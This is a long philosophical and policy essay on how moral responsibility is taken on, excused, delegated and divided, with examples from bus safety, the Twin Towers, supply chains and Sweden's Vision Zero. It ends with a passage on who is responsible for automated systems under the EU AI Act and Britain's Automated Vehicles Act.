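People sometimes take responsibility for things that nobody could have assigned to them. In van de Poel and Sand's example, a woman worries about dangerous traffic in her neighbourhood. She cannot install traffic lights or lower the speed limit, so it would be unreasonable to tell her that street safety is her responsibility. That responsibility belongs to officials or the city council. But if they do nothing, she may decide to take it on. She can acquire the control she lacked by organising her neighbours or standing for the council.

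Someone can take responsibility for making the streets safe before she has control over the outcome. For that decision to be reasonable, she must believe on good grounds that some process would make the streets safe and that she can gain enough influence over it. She then also has an obligation to increase her influence. This may take time that she owes to others, and a seat on the council would bring many responsibilities unrelated to traffic. Van de Poel and Sand therefore think that taking on a responsibility is often admirable but sometimes unwise or even wrong.

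They also think it can be morally required. This is more likely when the problem is urgent, when few others could solve it, and when the person has some connection with it, for example because she helped to cause it. Others can sometimes assign a person a task beyond her present control, as when a government asks a diplomat to resolve the conflict in the Middle East. But the task becomes a moral responsibility only if the diplomat voluntarily accepts it.

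It is less clear whether anyone could complain if the woman gave up. Under van de Poel's three-place formula, she must owe the outcome to someone, and at the start she has promised nobody anything. But if her neighbours abandon their own campaign because she has taken charge, they are relying on her, and under Adams's last thesis they would have grounds to complain.

### Two routes to accountability

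Van de Poel argued in 2011 that a person can become accountable for a bad outcome either by not properly carrying out a responsibility to prevent it or by breaching a duty and so causing it. In both cases, it is reasonable to hold her accountable only if conditions of capacity, causality and wrongdoing are met.

| Condition | Undischarged responsibility | Breached duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | She is a moral agent | She is a moral agent |
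| Causality | The outcome she had to prevent occurred, and she had some influence over whether it would | Her breach caused the outcome |
| Wrongdoing | She did not properly see to it that the outcome was avoided | She did not do what the duty required, or did what it forbade |

Suppose the brakes of a bus fail on a hill and nine passengers are injured. Nadia, the company's director, was responsible for their safety. Paul, a mechanic, had a duty to inspect the brakes on the first of every month. He skipped the May inspection, and Nadia, who had stopped reading the reports in March, did not notice.

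If the brake pads were worn, an inspection in May would have revealed the wear. In that case, Paul is accountable for the injuries because he breached his duty and the breach caused the crash. Nadia is accountable too, because she was responsible for the passengers' safety and had stopped checking on it. Both are adults of sound mind, so they meet the capacity condition.

Suppose instead that the brakes failed because of a crack inside a new part, which no inspection could have found. Paul is still accountable for skipping the inspection, but not for the injuries, because the bus would have crashed anyway. Nadia is still accountable for the injuries, because Van de Poel does not require that her neglect caused them. The causal condition is therefore weaker on the first route.

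He gives two reasons. The first is that it can be hard to establish what would have happened if a supervisor had done her job. The second is that the obligations differ in content. Nadia had to prevent the injuries, while Paul's duty concerned only an inspection, so his lapse is connected with the injuries only if it caused them.

Nadia might object that her neglect made no more difference than Paul's. This would be a good objection to blaming her for the injuries, since that blame requires that they depended on what she did. She can still deserve blame for ignoring the reports. Her objection is weaker against a request for an explanation, because the passengers did not know about the crack when they asked, and they were entitled to an answer such as "no inspection would have found it."

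The wrongdoing condition raises a different difficulty if Nadia supervised the company perfectly. If accountability required actual wrongdoing, the passengers would have no right to an explanation from her, yet they could not know this until she had explained. It seems better to require only a reasonable suspicion that she did something wrong, much as van de Poel and Sand require only a reasonable suspicion of control. The failure of a bus's brakes is enough to raise that suspicion, and Nadia must then show what she did. Adams goes further. He thinks Ed owes the college an explanation simply because the dormitory is late.

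### Excuses

Aristotle recognised ignorance and compulsion as excuses, and van de Poel holds that an accountable person is blameworthy unless she has a reasonable excuse of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually accept two conditions for praise and blame: the person must have had enough control over what she did, and she must have known or understood enough about it. Compulsion corresponds to the first condition and ignorance to the second.

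If the garage had sent Nadia convincing forged reports every month, she could plead ignorance. She would still have to explain to the passengers why buses with uninspected brakes were on the road. The forged reports would explain this and clear her of blame, but the passengers would not have been wrong to ask. Ignorance does not excuse a director who is at fault for it, for instance because she never opened the reports.

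Compulsion can also excuse someone from blame. If thieves had locked Paul in a storeroom on the day of the inspection, his employer could still ask why he had missed it, but could not blame him once he had explained. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of someone who suddenly slaps a friend during a conversation. The friend may demand an explanation, but if a medical condition caused an uncontrollable movement, the person who slapped her is not to blame. If she is seriously hurt, that person should still help her and call a doctor, so an excuse from blame does not always remove liability.

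### Leslie Robertson and the Twin Towers

Excuses limit how far others may blame a person, but she may accept more responsibility than they could place on her. Van de Poel's example is Leslie Robertson, the lead structural engineer of the World Trade Center's twin towers, which collapsed after hijackers flew airliners into them on 11 September 2001. In a television documentary, Robertson asked himself whether he felt guilty, and van de Poel noticed that he began to nod as he asked. Van de Poel suggests that the nod may have meant that Robertson took the blame, while his words meant that it would not be proper for others to blame him.

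In an essay for America's National Academy of Engineering, Robertson explains that his team designed the World Trade Center towers to withstand a Boeing 707 flying slowly, lost in fog and trying to land. The Boeing 767s that struck them hit much harder. Both towers survived the impact, but the jet fuel greatly intensified the fires, which weakened the towers until they fell. The team had prepared no design for such a fire. Robertson writes that they knew little about the effects of such fires, and that no fireproofing system then available could have controlled them.

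It is fair to ask why an engineer who planned for the aircraft did not plan for its fuel. If Robertson's answer is accurate, he has an excuse, because he did not know and was not at fault for not knowing. That answer is his own account of his work, so a full judgment would need other evidence. Yet he writes that, to the extent that the design contributed to the deaths, "the responsibility must surely rest with me". He adds that he could no doubt have made the towers stronger, and that the power to do so was almost entirely his.

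In an interview with Ellison in *How a dream was ruined*, Robertson said that with hindsight he would have made the towers sturdier, but that they might have fallen anyway. This is not an admission of fault. Engineers could make almost any building stronger, and Robertson points out that it takes careful thought to tell a sensible increase in strength from needless caution.

Robertson also told Ellison that he had a responsibility to explain to the families what his firm had done, even though only one of the about a thousand letters he had received was critical. He had fallen behind with his replies because he found it hard to decide what to say. Newsday's *Leslie Robertson* quotes him recalling that someone once invited him along to a psychiatrist's office.

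Adams explains why such a response is appropriate in someone who is not to blame. He discusses Nagel's case of a rescuer who carries a man out of a burning building but accidentally drops him from a twelfth-storey window. The rescuer need not feel guilty, but people would expect him to feel terrible about his own part in the death, not only sad, as a witness would. If he did not, it would suggest that he had never strongly wanted to save the man. Similarly, an engineer who felt no more about the collapse than any other New Yorker would seem not to have cared enough about keeping the people in his buildings safe.

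This carries a risk of self-absorption, which Adams sees in his own case. He was a child in the United States when it dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he had no part in the decision. He still says "we" dropped them, because he already belonged to the nation and shared in its war effort. He thinks his share of the responsibility demands humility, and that dwelling on his innocence would draw attention away from the victims. Dwelling on one's guilt can also draw attention away from them.

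Accepting responsibility in Robertson's way does not reduce the blame that anyone else deserves. The hijackers are to blame for the deaths, however much responsibility he accepts for the strength of the towers.

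## What happens to a responsibility when the work is delegated or divided?

Nadia, the director of the bus company, gave the job of inspecting brakes to Paul because he is a mechanic and she is not. Most people with large responsibilities have to rely on others in this way. Some outcomes depend on thousands of people who never agreed how to share the work.

### Delegation and supervision

Nadia gave Paul a duty when she assigned him the inspections, but she is still responsible for the passengers' safety. She owes them that outcome, and no agreement with Paul can release her from it. She no longer has to inspect the brakes herself, but she has a *supervisory duty* to check that Paul inspects them well enough to keep the passengers safe. This duty follows from Goodin's account of what it takes to see to an outcome, since Paul's inspections are part of the process Nadia has to monitor.

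Delegating work is different from passing on the whole responsibility. If Nadia retires and the board appoints Omar in her place, he becomes responsible for the passengers. She should warn him about any bus with suspect brakes, but after that she does not have to check his work.

While she is director, Nadia can also delegate the checking. She might hire Priya to read Paul's reports and inspect a few buses each month. Nadia then has to check that Priya does this, and if she delegates that task too, she has to check on whoever takes it over. It can seem that her supervision would never end.

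Supervision is still possible despite this regress, because Nadia can stop it at any point by doing the last check herself. Each new duty to check arises only because she has delegated the previous one. The checking need not take much time. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, 100 hours of inspections need ten hours of checking, one hour of checking the checks, and so on. Even an endless series of checks would take only about 11 hours in total.

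Extra layers can still do harm if people rely on one another too much. Suppose a careful inspector finds 90 per cent of dangerous faults. Two such inspectors working independently would together miss 1 per cent. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and finds only 60 per cent, together they would miss 16 per cent, more than the 10 per cent that one careful inspector would miss alone. Nadia also learns less with each layer, because she hears only what Priya thinks of what Paul wrote. She can reduce this danger by sometimes looking at a bus herself, or by letting drivers report faults directly to her.

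American nursing regulators teach nurses a checklist for delegating, called the "five rights": the right task, circumstances, person, directions and supervision. Nadia could use something similar. She has to choose a competent mechanic, tell him which faults matter most, and give him enough time and tools, as well as the authority to keep a bus off the road. Giving even a good mechanic twice as many buses as he can inspect is a bad process. She must then check his work, more often when he is new or when a fault could kill someone. She must also be ready to step in, which may mean having another garage she can call on.

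Too much supervision defeats the purpose of delegating. If Nadia repeated every inspection, she would save no time, and if she corrected every harmless difference between Paul's methods and her own, she would take away his discretion. She needs to find out whether his work keeps the brakes safe, but she can still let him decide the order in which he inspects the buses.

Supervision is harder when the delegate passes the work on to others. Young describes how the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an American importer. The importer passed the specifications to an exporter in the Philippines, which hired a contractor, which hired subcontractors, some of whom sent sewing out to people's homes. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and firms at the top of such chains often had no legal responsibility for what happened further down.

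Clothing companies used to argue that conditions in their suppliers' factories were beyond their control. Barry and Macdonald, in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, explain that campaigners replied by demanding that companies build systems to monitor their suppliers. People increasingly take due diligence in business to mean that a company must invest in finding out about harms in its supply chain and then take reasonable steps to avoid contributing to them. A company that chooses a supply chain too long to monitor cannot use its length as an excuse, because it could have bought from fewer suppliers.

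### Duties that nobody can delegate

The law sometimes holds a person or organisation liable for a delegate's carelessness even if they supervised the delegate perfectly. In July 2000, a ten-year-old English girl, Annie Woodland, suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson provided by an outside contractor. Someone who carefully chooses a competent contractor is not normally liable for the contractor's negligence. But in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the council responsible for the school had a *non-delegable duty* to its pupils.

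The name is slightly misleading, because the council was free to let someone else teach swimming. But if that person failed to take reasonable care, the council would be liable as if it had been careless itself. It would not be liable if a child was harmed even though everyone had taken reasonable care.

Lord Sumption, who gave the leading judgment, confined such duties to especially vulnerable or dependent people who are already in the defendant's care and have no control over how the defendant arranges it. The defendant must also have handed over part of the care itself to a contractor who was negligent in providing it. A pupil cannot choose her swimming teacher, and her parents rely on the school to look after her. It would be unfair if the school could reduce her protection by hiring a contractor instead of using its own staff.

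The court has been reluctant to extend these duties much further. In 2017, it held that a council had no non-delegable duty to protect children in its care from abuse by foster parents, although it found the council liable on another ground.

### The problem of many hands

Delegation begins with one person responsible for the outcome, but in a large organisation there may be no such person. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this *the problem of many hands*. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in different ways, so it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson was not satisfied with blaming whoever is at the top, who may have known nothing, or everyone together, which ignores what each official did. *Research funders' roles and perceived responsibilities*, a study of how clinical research gets into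 practice in Sweden, warns that a task may become nobody's responsibility if a whole team is responsible for it.

In *The Problem of Many Hands*, van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues (2011) use climate change as their example and define the problem as a morally problematic gap in the distribution of responsibility. Whether a gap is morally problematic depends on why people want to distribute responsibility, and their reasons for assigning blame differ from their reasons for assigning obligations.

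A woman who drives to work might emit two tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The world emits more than 50 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, so her share is less than one part in 25 billion. If she stopped driving, no drought would be noticeably milder. She may have no bus to take, and earlier generations of drivers did not know that their exhaust was warming the planet. Many people could offer such excuses, so perhaps no individual deserves blame for climate change as a whole, though some may deserve it for more specific wrongs, such as misleading the public about the science.

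This gap in blame is not obviously a problem. If blame is meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve, and nobody has done anything wrong, nothing is missing. The gap matters more if blame is meant to discourage further harm, or to give victims someone who has to answer to them.

A gap in obligation is worse, because if nobody has to limit the warming, it will probably continue. But people can close this gap without settling who is to blame, by assigning responsibilities to governments, which have far more control over emissions than a commuter has. The commuter cannot keep the climate stable, but she may still have an obligation to do her part. *Taxing Meat*, which is about antibiotic resistance, argues that members of a group should bear a fair share of the burden of preventing a collective harm, even if each member's effect is imperceptible. For the commuter, this might mean accepting a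 fuel tax and voting for a better bus service.

In their 2015 book, van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart define the problem of many hands more narrowly, as a situation where it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not to hold any of its members responsible. Their collectives include organised groups, people acting jointly, and "occasional collections", whose members have no common aim but can reasonably be expected to form a group to prevent harm or do good.

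Suppose five strangers on a beach could save a swimmer by forming a human chain, but they stand and watch. They might be an occasional collection. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* objects that a random collection has no responsibility beyond that of its individual members. If one of the five had tried to organise the others and they had ignored her, we would blame only the other four, each for refusing to help. On this view, the beach is not a case of many hands under the 2015 definition, because the individuals are responsible. The 2011 definition avoids the dispute because it requires only a problematic gap, whether or not the collective must fill it.

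### Complete, fair and effective distributions

A good distribution of responsibility should be *complete*, so that everything that matters is someone's responsibility. It should also be *fair* to the people who bear the burdens, and *effective* in securing the outcome. These tests can favour assigning a responsibility to different people.

*Pharmaceutical Pollution from Human Use and the Polluter Pays Principle* discusses medicines that end up in rivers after people take them. Drug producers, doctors, patients and wastewater plant operators could each be made responsible for dealing with this. The usual reasons for making someone fix a bad situation are fault, causal contribution, membership of a community, and capacity. A patient contributes to the pollution but is not at fault for taking medicine she needs. A plant operator may be able to filter the water most effectively, but it did not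 make or take the drugs, so it seems unfair to charge it for the filters. One solution is to make the operator responsible for cleaning the water and the producers responsible for paying. This would be effective and fairer, provided that someone makes sure the producers pay.

A reviewer of the 2015 book points out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that even a consequentialist would not always give responsibility for an outcome to the person best able to secure it, because that person might do more good elsewhere. A surgeon may be the best person in a hospital at arranging rotas, but patients would suffer if she spent her mornings doing that instead of operating.

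Making someone responsible for every danger can be unfair when a danger has no natural owner. If a chemical leaks from a site whose owner went bankrupt decades ago, the current neighbours may be the only people who can fence it off today. It is unfair to leave the work to them, but the site is dangerous if nobody does it. The best arrangement might be for the neighbours to put up a fence now and for the government to take over and repay them.

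### Voids and fragmented responsibility

Some of these conflicts may be unavoidable. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees prove a theorem about accountability for outcomes that several people bring about together. They hold a person responsible for a feature of an outcome if she is a capable agent, her action contributed to that feature, and she could have chosen an action less likely to contribute to it.

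An action contributes to a result if it is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for that result. By this test, all three people in the poisoned lake case contributed, because each one's dose was a necessary part of a pair that was enough to poison the lake.

The theorem concerns two defects that a group's way of making decisions can have. A *responsibility void* is an outcome for which nobody is responsible. Responsibility is *fragmented* when different people are responsible for different features of an outcome.

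Braham and van Hees illustrate a responsibility void with two friends who arranged to meet but forgot to say where. There are two equally likely places, and the friends go to different ones. Neither could have improved their chance of meeting, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting.

Their example of fragmentation is a committee that has to appoint an economist. Alice and Ben both work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben. A member who voted for Alice is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist, since she could have made this less likely by voting for Charlie, but she is not responsible for the appointment of a man. A member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the appointment of a man but not for that of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for both.

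Braham and van Hees prove that any decision procedure without a *dictator* allows voids or fragmentation. A dictator here is someone who can bring about any of the possible outcomes whatever the others do.

The theorem assumes that there are at least three possible outcomes, that only individuals can be responsible, and that their formal roles matter only through the choices they have. The model treats every available alternative as reasonable, and it counts almost any grouping of outcomes as a feature for which someone could be responsible, including trivial ones such as the appointment of a bald candidate. Braham and van Hees accept that it would not matter if no one were responsible for appointing a bald candidate, but reply that the proof does not need all these features, so responsibility voids are unlikely to be confined to trivial ones.

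The theorem allows that some decisions can avoid both a void and fragmentation. One abstract example could describe three officials deciding whether to launch a rocket. Any one of them can cancel the launch. If nobody cancels, any one of them can postpone it, and the rocket goes up only if all three vote to launch. If each expects the others to vote for launching, and all three do, each is responsible for every feature of the result, so there is no void or fragmentation. But if one unexpectedly votes to cancel, that official is responsible for every feature of the cancellation, while the other two are responsible only for not postponing the launch.

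Some apparent responsibility voids also turn out not to be real. Suppose three trustees vote separately on whether Ruth's care home needs an alarm system, whether it would work, and whether they can afford it. They will buy it if a majority votes "yes" on each question. Each trustee votes "no" on a different question, so all three oppose the purchase, but each question passes by two votes to one and they buy the alarm. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that nobody may be individually responsible in cases like this. Braham and van Hees answer that any trustee could have stopped the purchase by voting "no" on one more question. This answer works only if it is reasonable to vote against one's beliefs to get the right result, and they think it is. They had already argued in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) that philosophers are too quick to find shortfalls in individual responsibility.

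Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation rather than a dictator or responsibility voids. A dictator would be undesirable and often impossible to arrange, and voids could let managers escape responsibility for disasters. But fragmentation makes it harder to compare how much each person owes, and people with equal votes can be responsible for different things.

People can also be responsible for an outcome they did not want. In the 2000 American presidential election, most of Ralph Nader's voters in Florida strongly preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, who won the state. On Braham and van Hees's account, they were responsible for Bush's victory because they could have made it less likely by voting for Gore. If they had voted for Gore, however, they would have been responsible for Nader's defeat.

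The theorem concerns accountability for what has already happened, so it does not prevent anyone from assigning obligations beforehand. The two friends could have agreed that one of them would ring in the morning to confirm the place. If she forgot, she would be accountable for the missed meeting, and there would be no void. This is consistent with the theorem, because the friends would no longer be equally responsible.

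### How much should each person do?

Young's *social connection model* covers injustices that thousands of people help to produce by following accepted rules. Everyone who contributes to the process shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it. Young contrasts this with a *liability model*, which traces a particular harm to particular people. A factory manager who hires thugs to beat workers is liable for the beatings, but punishing him does not absolve the retailers who profit from cheap labour or the shoppers who buy the clothes. No shopper can change the industry alone, so she can meet her responsibility only by joining others. The workers share the responsibility too, because they know the factories best and have the strongest interest in changing them.

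In a later version of the paper (2006), Young offered four parameters to help people decide what to do: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. A large retailer has the *power* to change its suppliers' terms. A well-off shopper has the *privilege* of benefiting from the system and can afford to pay more. The workers have an *interest* in better conditions. A union or student group has the *collective ability* to act because its members are already organised.

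These parameters help each person choose where to put her effort, but they do not divide the work exactly. Everyone could do something reasonable by Young's standards while nobody inspected the fire exits of a particular factory. Her model therefore explains why people should organise, but once organised, they still need to assign particular responsibilities.

Barry and Macdonald doubt that Young needed a separate model. They argue that people can be liable for a harm even if, as with the lake, no single contribution was necessary, and that blaming one contributor does not excuse the rest. When nobody can trace which firm caused which injury, a court could divide the costs according to each firm's share of the network. They also dispute Young's worry that blame makes people defensive and unwilling to cooperate. Campaigns that blamed Nike drew more consumers into the anti-sweatshop movement,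 and pressure on individual companies led some of them to join common schemes for monitoring factories. These cases are good evidence that blame can mobilise people, but they do not show that shoppers are to blame for sweatshops. Young's model still explains why someone who has done nothing wrong may have to help.

Institutions can divide responsibility by assigning different moral concerns to different people. Henry Richardson's 1999 essay "Institutionally Divided Moral Responsibility" examines this practice. In a criminal court, for example, a defence lawyer looks after the interests of the accused, and a judge is responsible for keeping the trial fair. Each can do her part well because she does not have to weigh every concern. But this works only if the division is complete. If the defence lawyer is incompetent, the accused suffers unless the judge or someone else has the authority to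 step in.

Another possibility is to let the participants decide how to divide the responsibility. Neelke Doorn's *A procedural approach to distributing responsibility* (2015), a chapter of van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart's book, draws on John Rawls's idea of an *overlapping consensus*, in which people accept the same arrangement for different moral reasons. The participants help design the procedure, and in doing so they are supposed to reflect on their judgments and theories until they can agree on what is fair.

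The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that people who disagree about what fairness is will agree on whether a particular distribution is fair. Their views may not overlap on any case. A defender could reply that people often agree on a case more easily than on a theory. For example, a utilitarian and a Kantian may both want a mechanic to check the brakes. But this reply does not help when people disagree about the case itself, and then someone needs the authority to decide.

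Robaey, Spruit and van de Poel (2017) tried out such a discussion in a workshop, described in *The Food Warden*. They asked 11 people from industry, government and science to consider an imaginary product, a packet of bacteria inside meat packaging that would show when the meat had gone off. The participants divided responsibility for safety between six phases, from research to waste disposal, and then discussed whom to blame in an imagined catastrophe. The organisers concluded that researchers could not deal with every safety problem during development, and that what people should be responsible for depends partly on their capacities. Consumers, for example, need clear instructions to use the product safely. But none of the invited civil society groups came, so nobody spoke for consumers, and a group can easily agree to give responsibilities to people who are absent.

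### Modelling responsibilities

In the 2000s, the software engineer Ian Sommerville and colleagues proposed a more practical way to find gaps, called *responsibility modelling*, for systems that combine people, organisations and computers. They define a responsibility as an agent's duty to achieve, maintain or avoid some state, within the norms of the organisation and society. The model records who has each responsibility and what information and resources they need, but does not fix the steps they must take. This makes it useful for emergencies, when people often have to improvise.

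Part of a model for evacuating an imaginary town before a flood might look like this.

| Outcome to secure | Who is responsible | What they need | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents know when to leave | Police | River forecasts, a list of addresses | The forecasts go only to the council |
| Care home residents reach safety | Council and ambulance service | Vehicles, medical details | Each may expect the other to act |
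| A shelter is open | Nobody | Keys, staff, food | Nobody has been told to open it |
| The forecasts are up to date | One duty officer | Working river gauges | There is no deputy if she is ill |

A list of tasks might hide these weaknesses, because an entry such as "Send vehicles to the care home" can look complete without specifying who has to make sure the residents arrive. The model cannot show whether the assignments are fair, and its accuracy depends on how well the people who built it know how the town really works. For example, if the police have an informal arrangement to get forecasts by telephone, the first weakness may not exist.

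### Vision Zero

Sweden has tried to redistribute responsibility for a whole transport system. In 1997, its parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term goal is that nobody is killed or seriously injured on the roads. According to the paper *Vision zero*, Sweden already had one of the world's lowest rates of road casualties, but the policy's supporters argued that mobility did not justify any death.

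Under Vision Zero, the designers of the road system are ultimately responsible for safety, even though conventional analyses attribute about 90 to 95 per cent of crashes to road users. Whether a road user's mistake is deadly can depend on how the road is built. A driver who glances at his phone may drift out of his lane, but a barrier can keep him from hitting an oncoming lorry. Road users must still obey the rules, but if they fail to, the designers must take further steps to prevent deaths and serious injuries. *Visualization and Analysis of Global Vision Zero Studies and Policy Orientation* gives the example of speed humps in front of pedestrian crossings.

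The designers can choose their methods, but the limits of the human body constrain their choice. In 1999, Claes Tingvall and Narelle Haworth proposed a maximum of 30 km/h where cars could hit pedestrians, and 70 km/h where they could collide head-on. A road authority that wants faster traffic therefore has to separate the opposing lanes. Sweden put barriers down the middle of many rural roads and installed speed cameras.

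Road deaths in Sweden fell from 541 in 1997 to 229 in 2023, a drop of 58 per cent, even though the population grew. But deaths rose to 591 in 2000, and the country missed its first target of no more than 270 deaths in 2007, when 471 people died. It met its next target, of 220 by 2020, with 204 deaths, but the pandemic had reduced traffic.

These figures do not show how much of the improvement came from assigning responsibility differently. Cars and emergency medicine also improved over the same period. Great Britain, which had no national Vision Zero policy in 1997, reduced its road deaths by about 55 per cent in that time. Sweden has excluded suicides from its official count since 2010, which makes the later figures slightly lower. The evidence is stronger for particular measures, such as median barriers, than for the policy as a whole.

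Preventing deaths is also only part of the goal. *Factors related to the increasing number of seriously injured cyclists and pedestrians* examines a Swedish urban region where serious injuries in these groups rose between 2003 and 2017. Barriers between lanes of cars do not protect cyclists from injury when they slip on ice.

Vision Zero did not make designers legally liable for every death, and the police still prosecute dangerous drivers. The policy also leaves open who the designers are. *Polish Experience of Implementing Vision Zero* lists planners, the motor industry, road maintenance, the emergency services, government and parliament as designers. With so many bodies sharing the ultimate responsibility, the problem of many hands could return among them. After a fatal crash on an icy bend, the road authority could blame the maintenance contractor, the contractor could blame its budget,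 and parliament could blame the road authority. To prevent this, someone has to be responsible for ensuring that one of them fixes the bend.

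## Who is made responsible for the future conduct of automated systems?

When Nadia delegated the brake inspections to Paul, he took over many of the choices about how to do them. A machine can also take over work, but the people who design it, set it up or decide to use it make many of those choices in advance. To assign responsibility for what a machine will do, one has to know who makes which choices, and when.

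### How automation moves choices

The engineer Thomas Sheridan studied people who supervise a machine instead of doing its work themselves. He called this *supervisory control*. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) summarises what his supervisor does: she plans the task, teaches the computer the plan, monitors the machine as it works, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the result.

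A ship's captain who uses an autopilot plots a route around the ice, enters it, watches the instruments, takes the wheel if the ship drifts, and plans her next voyage differently if this one goes badly. She no longer chooses each movement of the rudder, but she decides where the ship goes and when the autopilot may steer it, so she can still be responsible for a safe passage.

In large organisations, the people who plan and teach are often not the people who work at the screen. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traced this separation in two Dutch public services. Officials who awarded student grants used to judge each case themselves, and often knew the students. They might estimate a shopkeeper's income when he kept no proper accounts, or give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When one student arrived by car, the head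 of the department decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986 the computer decided without them, and an official looked at an application only if the student objected.

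Speeding fines changed more suddenly, in 1990. Before then, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign was missing. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency's computer issued a fixed fine, whatever the circumstances.

Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had passed to the designers of these systems, who must decide what a vague legal term means before a computer can apply it. For example, the designers of the grants system turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation.

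This shift changes who can be responsible for what. A clerk who types in application forms can have a duty to type them accurately, but she cannot be responsible for every student getting the right grant, because she cannot correct the process if it goes wrong. The designers can correct it in ordinary cases, but they never meet the applicants whose circumstances they failed to foresee, so somebody else has to be able to notice such applicants and change the decisions. A designer's mistake also harms more people than an official's unfairness, because a wrong definition harms everyone it covers until someone corrects it, not just the students whose files one official handles.

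Citizens may find it hard to hold the designers of automated systems to account. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) notes that public bodies often outsource design to private companies, which may be unwilling to disclose how their systems work.

Bovens and Zouridis thought that this kind of automation suited laws with an if/then structure, which programmers can turn into a decision tree. They thought it worked much less well for laws that set goals and leave an official to weigh the interests involved. In Goodin's terms, duties were easier to automate than responsibilities. *AI agents* have weakened that limit. These systems can pursue a goal by planning the steps, using software tools and acting with little supervision, so a user can now hand over much of the choice of process as well.

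### Two legal assignments

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives two parties separate responsibilities for the human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select staff or banks use to assess borrowers. Article 14 requires the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the *deployer*, which uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to follow the provider's instructions for use.

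Suppose a bank buys a system that scores loan applicants. The provider has failed if the software gives loan officers no way to overrule a score, and the bank has failed if it disciplines officers for overruling one.

Both parties have some discretion. The provider must choose measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and may build them into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when carrying them out. The Act prescribes more of the process for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

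The two parties owe effective oversight, not a fair decision in every case. Even effective oversight is hard to verify. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that a regulator can see whether a company has appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether the overseer could really override the system. Inspectors therefore mostly have to judge from procedures whether the overseer has the capability the law requires.

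These obligations do not apply yet. According to Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment and credit. For high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility for self-driving vehicles between three parties. One of them, the *authorised self-driving entity*, is usually a manufacturer or software developer and must ensure that the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally. Ministers must publish safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

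The *user in charge* sits where she could take control. While the system is driving, she does not have to watch the road, and she commits no offence if the car speeds. But she must be fit to drive and must take over when the system signals her to. If she has not taken over by the end of the time allowed for the handover, she loses her immunity. She also remains responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance.

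When a journey has no user in charge, as in a driverless taxi, a *licensed operator* must detect and respond to problems such as a breakdown.

| Who is responsible | What they must secure | What they may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (EU) | People can oversee the system effectively | How to make this possible, in proportion to the risk |
| Deployer (EU) | Competent people with enough authority oversee the system | Whom to appoint and how to organise their work, within the provider's instructions |
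| Authorised entity (Britain) | The vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally | How to engineer this, within the terms of the authorisation |
| User in charge (Britain) | She takes over when the system signals | What to do until then, if she stays fit and ready to drive |
| Licensed operator (Britain) | Someone detects and deals with problems on the journey | Staff and methods, within the terms of the licence |

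The companies have responsibilities in Goodin's sense, because they must achieve a result but may choose the staff and methods. The user in charge mainly has a duty, because she has to take the wheel herself. The AI Act relies on the person nearest to the machine being able to overrule it, whereas the British Act relieves her of responsibility for the driving while she is not in control.

The British scheme is not fully in operation either. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but ministers must make detailed regulations before they can authorise vehicles. In June 2025, the government said it planned to start a permit scheme for small pilots of driverless taxis and bus-like services in spring 2026, and to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, nobody will be a user in charge before then.

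Hedlund (2022), in *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, considers three reasons lawmakers might make a particular party responsible: it may have contributed to the problem, may benefit from the technology, or may be in a position to act. A provider often qualifies on all three grounds. Hedlund found that the documents preceding the AI Act made designers and other technical experts responsible for building ethics into AI systems, but left open which values to build in and how to choose them. Designers given this task have the same kind of discretion as their Dutch predecessors, but over a much more contentious matter.

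### The responsibility gap

Both laws assume that somebody has enough control over a system to be responsible for it. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias denied this for machines that learn from experience after they enter use. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can know and control what it will do.
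2. Nobody can adequately predict or control what a learning machine will do.
3. So nobody is responsible for what it does.

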